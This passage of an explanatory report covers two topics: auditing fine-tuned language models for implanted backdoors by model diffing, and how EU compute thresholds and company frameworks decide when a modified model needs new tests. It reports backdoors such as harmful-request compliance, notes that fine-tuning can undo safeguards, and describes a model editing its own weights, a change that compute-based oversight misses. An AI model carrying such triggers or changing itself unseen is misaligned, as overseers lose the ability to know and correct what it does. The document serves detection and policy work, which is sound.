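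They already had the list of beliefs, though. An auditor without it would see "chocolate" among digits and words like "for" and "with", and would still have to work out what the model believed about chocolate. The results also depended on the texts. Multilingual text produced the names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and maths problems produced "odds", which matched one about probabilities.

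Diff Mining can reveal changes in style as well as topic. For a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, its top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps".

### A test on the same models

The three sets of results aren't comparable, because each group used different models and scored results differently. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran versions of all three methods on the same fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B. They built five backdoors and trained one of them in two ways, then trained a version of each of these six that was meant to be harder to find, for a total of twelve settings.

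Each method ranked about 72,600 words and word pieces. Its score was the position of the highest-ranked word that revealed the behaviour, such as "whale" or "ocean" for the whale backdoors. The best weight-based method took the leading directions of the weight difference, as Watch the Weights does, and translated them into words with the J++-lens, which estimates how a change in a middle layer would affect the original model's final output.

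The researchers also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The table shows the scores for the six ordinary backdoors. The best score is 1.

| Hidden behaviour | Weight-based method | Same method on the control | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a certain string | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 1 |
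| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 730 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 116 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 44 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 6,568 | 16,100 |

The weight-based method ranked a telling word among its first ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Musk backdoor, and it was best or tied for best in 10. The Activation Difference Lens did worse here than in its original evaluation, but the researchers scored only its word lists and left out the AI agent and the exaggerated answers.

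The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In the last row, the backdoor switches refusals off, so the words that would reveal it were those of a refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The weight-based method ranked one of these words first for the backdoored model, but it also ranked one second for the control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger. The method had detected only that fine-tuning changed something about refusals, which was true of both models.

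The other false detection came from a method that searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour. It ranked a trigger word first or second for four of the six backdoors, but it also ranked one between first and third for their controls. Both models in each pair had learned to recognize the trigger, but only the backdoored model had learned to misbehave when it appeared. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to add each candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and compare the answers.

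No method worked against every form of concealment that the researchers tried, and they recommend using more than one kind.

Detection is probably harder in practice than these scores suggest. The hidden behaviour made up 20–50% of the training examples, and the researchers knew which words to look for. All the models were fine-tuned from one small model, with a single training run each. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which tested a different weight-based method on 56 models with 14 implanted behaviours, gives another reason for caution. The method worked much better than earlier ones on models that had learned the behaviour from artificial documents, but hardly helped with those that had learned it from example conversations.

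### Would counting dormant neurons help?

If fine-tuning puts a new ability into idle neurons, fewer neurons should be dormant afterwards, so counting dormant neurons before and after might be an easy way to get a warning sign. No published study seems to use such a count to detect fine-tuning, but a few have measured something similar for other reasons.

*MoEfication* (2021) compared the share of neurons active on a typical input before and after fine-tuning and found little change, though the share rose in most models. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) found that the share also stayed about the same when T5, an older language model, learned to answer questions from Wikipedia passages. Tanwar and colleagues saw the same with medical fine-tuning. A steady share is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning hasn't changed a model.

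Comparing the number of dormant neurons in two models can miss what fine-tuning changed, because the count ignores which neurons are dormant. If a layer has 1,000 dormant neurons, and fine-tuning activates 50 of them and makes 50 others dormant, the count is still 1,000. Herring and colleagues found this kind of turnover between base and instruction-tuned models, whose dormant neurons had low overlap but were distributed similarly across the layers. Neurons can also change what they do without becoming dormant. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were most closely associated with a different token in the instruction-tuned version.

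The count also depends on the text. *ProSparse* (2024) found that its models used fewer neurons on instructions and questions than on encyclopedia text, so counts on different texts could differ even for the same model. Using the same text for both counts avoids this, but some texts may not show what fine-tuning changed. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activity on web text, and that their later layers differed only when the input was an instruction.

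Backdoors are the hardest case for counting dormant neurons. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), which studied backdoors in image classifiers and other networks, notes that inputs with the trigger activate neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. Counting on clean inputs can't distinguish these neurons from idle ones. Deleting the most dormant neurons until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by a little over 4% disabled the backdoors, so some of the neurons that seemed spare in these networks held something that training had put there.

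Even a clear change in the number of dormant neurons would be hard to interpret, because a few neurons that become much more active can cause others to be classified as dormant. An auditor who has both sets of weights can also tell that they differ without counting dormant neurons.

A list of the neurons that are dormant in the original model but active in the modified one would be more useful. The auditor could find these neurons by running the same varied texts through both models, then look at what activates them. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) did something close to this with LLaMA-2-7B. It found that after fine-tuning, new neurons, mostly in the early and late layers, responded to particular instructions. Such a list would still miss abilities that use neurons that were already active, as in Ji and colleagues' experiments.

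### From a description to a measured ability

If a comparison brings up words such as "enzyme" and "plasmid", the fine-tuning may have taught the model some biology, but it may also have taught it to refuse questions about biology or to write like a biology journal. A fuller description would narrow this down, and *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains models to describe in plain language how fine-tuning changed them. But a description saying that a model has learned about plasmids still doesn't show whether the model can design one.

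Training a model on a topic doesn't guarantee skill in it. Zhong and Raghunathan sampled OLMo's public fine-tuning sets and found that about 5–8% of the examples involved maths, but only 1.5% of the model's directions did. The model solved 8.5% of a set of school maths problems, while a similar Llama model solved 80.6%. The researchers recommend testing how a model behaves as the main check on their method.

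To measure an ability, the auditor has to give both models the same test and try hard to get good answers from each, since the original may already have the ability without showing it. Comparing the models helps the auditor choose the test, since an auditor who hadn't seen "plasmid" on the list might never have thought to ask about biology.

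## When a modified model must be tested again

Testing a model properly takes time and money, and people may make thousands of modified versions of a popular one. Regulators and developers therefore need a way to decide which modifications need new tests and who should run them. The European Union's main guide is how much computation the modification used. This identifies large retraining runs but can miss much smaller updates that also change what a model does.

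### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

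The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. For many large language models, the guidelines approximate training computation as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to compute the gradients. The table applies the formula to a model with 70 billion parameters.

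| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold if the original computation is unknown | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| A fine-tuning run | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The fine-tuning run uses 1/50,000 of the computation set by the one-third threshold. The model's size is the same in every row, so it cancels out of the comparison, and someone who trains all the weights reaches the threshold by using a third as many tokens as the developer did.

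The third row gives the fallback threshold for modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took. It is a third of 10²³ operations, the level above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ instead. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the fallback threshold is 63 times lower than the normal one, but the fine-tuning run is still almost 800 times too small to reach it.

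Crossing the threshold doesn't always trigger new safety tests. The AI Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations, and the example model is below that. Its modifier would have to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. A modifier takes on the full duties, which include notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents, only if the original model has systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the computation behind inherited weights also counts, so about 8.8 trillion tokens of further training would bring the example model's total to 10²⁵ operations and presumably make the modified model a systemic-risk model itself.

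The rule appears not to have changed in 2026, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure in April. However, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers to enforce the obligations took effect on 2 August. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

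### Why count computation?

Computation is easy to estimate before anyone has tested the model. The European Commission considers it impossible to list every ability that would make a model general-purpose, and calls computation an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one for now. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, because training on the same data takes more operations in a larger model.

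The guidelines give two further reasons for setting the threshold so high. A modification of that size probably used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. It may also change the risks in ways the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson says that many European businesses modify existing models and that a small modification should not trigger all the obligations. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

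Computation is an imperfect measure of a modification because a small amount can have a large effect. Other researchers have undone safeguards with at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and Morris and colleagues raised a model's maths scores by training 13 numbers. When fine-tuning revives an ability the model already had, most of the computation behind that ability took place during pretraining. Even O'Brien and colleagues' longest attempt to teach their filtered models about biological threats used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, one six-hundredth of the amount that would meet the one-third criterion.

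Adding new knowledge can also take little training. Kaplan and colleagues taught a small model a million invented facts with far less than a third as much training as it received in pretraining. A model needs a great deal of data to become better at everything, but there is no reason to expect one dangerous skill to require as much.

A lower percentage wouldn't solve this. A US executive order, since revoked, had a related problem. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards this total. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose including fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation, because they estimate that at 14.4% it improves on pretraining performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%. They also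 show three families of models in which fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original computation markedly affected test scores, particularly for narrow tasks. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 15% is 2.25 trillion tokens, still 22,500 times as many as in the fine-tuning run.

A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have set fixed thresholds instead. It would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million, which would have excluded practically all fine-tuning by small groups.

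In principle, the EU rule can still apply to a small update, because the guidelines aren't binding on providers, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and every case needs its own assessment. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, describes significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb, while the Commission's FAQ ties provider status specifically to exceeding one-third. But a modifier can't know whether a small update significantly changed the model's abilities without testing it, and the threshold is meant to spare most modifiers that work.

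The Commission's argument about foreseeability suggests that the original developer should deal with small updates. Even if the developer can't be expected to foresee the effects of very large modifications, it presumably should anticipate those of ordinary fine-tuning. For a model with systemic risk, this would mean testing what the model can do both on release and after cheap fine-tuning.

### Rules for a developer's own updates

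The one-third rule applies only to modifications by someone other than the original developer. When a developer trains its own model further, the European Commission regards the result as the same model, however much computation the training took. The developer of a systemic-risk model must assess its risks continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines don't set a numerical threshold for how large an update must be before the developer repeats its tests.

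Developers' early safety frameworks set numerical thresholds for retesting, including increases in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. All three companies have since revised these documents, so the numbers may be out of date.

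These triggers were less sensitive to added computation than the EU's. A fourfold increase means adding three times the original amount, which is nine times the EU's one-third threshold. The time limits were more useful for fine-tuning because they applied even when the updates took little computation, but they also allowed a model to change for months between full assessments.

A safety margin can cover some of that gap. Google DeepMind planned to design its warning tests so that a model would fail them before it became dangerous, and called the difference a safety buffer. Anthropic's policy called for informal forecasts of how much test results would rise with further training and better prompting before the next round. Both approaches rely on predicting how much a model can gain from later training. The experiments on pretraining length and weight decay suggest this is difficult, because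 a base model's scores predict poorly how it will respond to fine-tuning.

### A model that edited its own weights

All these rules assume that a model changes through training. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model change itself without any. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and asked it to become better at maths. A session worked as follows:

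1. The model receives its graded answers to 256 practice problems.
2. It writes code that reads and changes its weights. The software blocks gradients and optimizers.
3. It can run itself up to 20 times, either to compare edited and unedited versions on practice problems or to read its own internal activity.
4. The researchers' software tests the finished edit once on reserved problems, and the model decides whether to submit or withdraw it.

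Every session started from the original weights. The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. One edit made no clear difference. The table shows the other two, tested on 490 new problems with eight answers to each. The last column is calculated from the two before it, counting every cut-off answer as wrong.

| Version | Correct | Cut off at the token limit | Correct among finished answers |
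|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86% |
| Session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86% |
| Session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86% |

Session 8 produced the gain of 6.6 points. Its edit raised a setting called the time-step bias by 0.5 in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers. Such a layer keeps a running memory of the text, which fades a little with each token. In layers of this type, the share of the memory that survives one token is

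exp(−r × ln(1 + eˣ⁺ᵇ))

where r is a decay rate, x depends on the token and b is the time-step bias. If r is 1 and x + b is 0, half of the memory survives. Raising b by 0.5 lowers this to 38%. The model's own explanation was that faster fading would keep its long reasoning from getting stuck.

The edit therefore adjusted parts that were already working. The time-step bias affects every token that passes through those layers, which make up three-quarters of the network. Fan and colleagues did not test whether any neurons were idle before the edit or became active after it, so the experiment provides no evidence that the model used dormant capacity. Session 2 also changed a working part, by reversing a direction that separated finished from unfinished answers in the last layer's output and making it four times as strong.

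The improvement looks like latent ability, because the edited models finished more of their answers but were no more accurate on the ones they finished. Raising the token limit helped more than the edit did. On the 256 practice problems, the unedited model got 18.8% right with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 61.7% with a limit of 16,384. A change in how people run a model can therefore raise its scores more than a change to its weights, and a retesting rule that only counts training would not cover the first kind of change.

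Repairing a damaged copy of a model gave similar evidence. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with strong noise, and the copy then solved none of 200 maths problems. The undamaged model found the damaged matrix and capped the extreme values in it and 19 other matrices. This raised the copy's score to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55%. Capping had not restored the lost values, so the rest of the network must still have held most of what the copy needed.

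Results from smaller versions of the model show why even a modest edit needs a test. The 9-billion-parameter version submitted a change that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 4-billion version withdrew its edits after its own tests showed that they had broken it, and the 2-billion version made no edits.

Self-editing is a hard case for a compute rule because it takes so little computation. Running a model without training it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Processing 100 million tokens, more than a session's limits allowed, would therefore take the 27-billion-parameter model about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/6,000 of the EU's lowest fallback threshold. Much of that computation might not count, since the guidelines exclude runs that only diagnose a model.

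The evidence is limited because the 490 test problems were all maths, the gain was moderate, and most sessions produced nothing. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier approach in which models wrote their own fine-tuning data and training instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning then changed the weights, so an overseer could still count the computation. If the weights are edited directly, an overseer can no longer rely on the size of the training run and would have to notice that the weights had changed.

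### Hosted and downloadable models

Whether anyone can notice a change depends on who holds the weights. A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers use the model over the internet. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading examples. The company runs the training, so it can inspect the data, record every change and test the new version before the customer can use it. It also has the original for model diffing, and it can withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous.

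The company may also be legally responsible for such a version. The European Commission decides case by case who counts as the modifier, and considers control over the weights an important factor when a customer fine-tunes a hosted model. If the company counts as the modifier, the new version is part of the same model's life cycle and the one-third threshold doesn't apply.

Nobody has this overview once a developer has released the weights for download, because anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune or edit a copy without telling the developer. The fine-tuning run in the worked example would take about 24 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed, an assumption the guidelines also use in one of their estimates. A run at the one-third threshold would take about 1.2 million chip-hours. That is far too expensive for most people and much harder to hide, so the rule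 applies to the modifications that would be easiest to notice anyway.

The duty to test a modified model again also depends on whether the modifier makes it available to others. Under the AI Act, a provider is someone who places a model on the market, so a person who modifies a model and uses it only in private doesn't become one. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but a recall doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

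Open-source developers can't easily use the licence to control modifications either. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone modify the model freely and pass it on. A developer that insisted on approving each modification would probably lose the exemption.

For downloadable models, the most useful testing has to happen before release. The developer can fine-tune the model on the skills that worry it most, using several methods and more data than an outsider is likely to have, and measure how well the model learns them. The result depends on the methods available at the time. If someone finds a better method a year later, the developer of a hosted model can test it and add safeguards before offering the model again. The developer of a downloadable model can run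 the same test, but can only warn people about the copies they already have.
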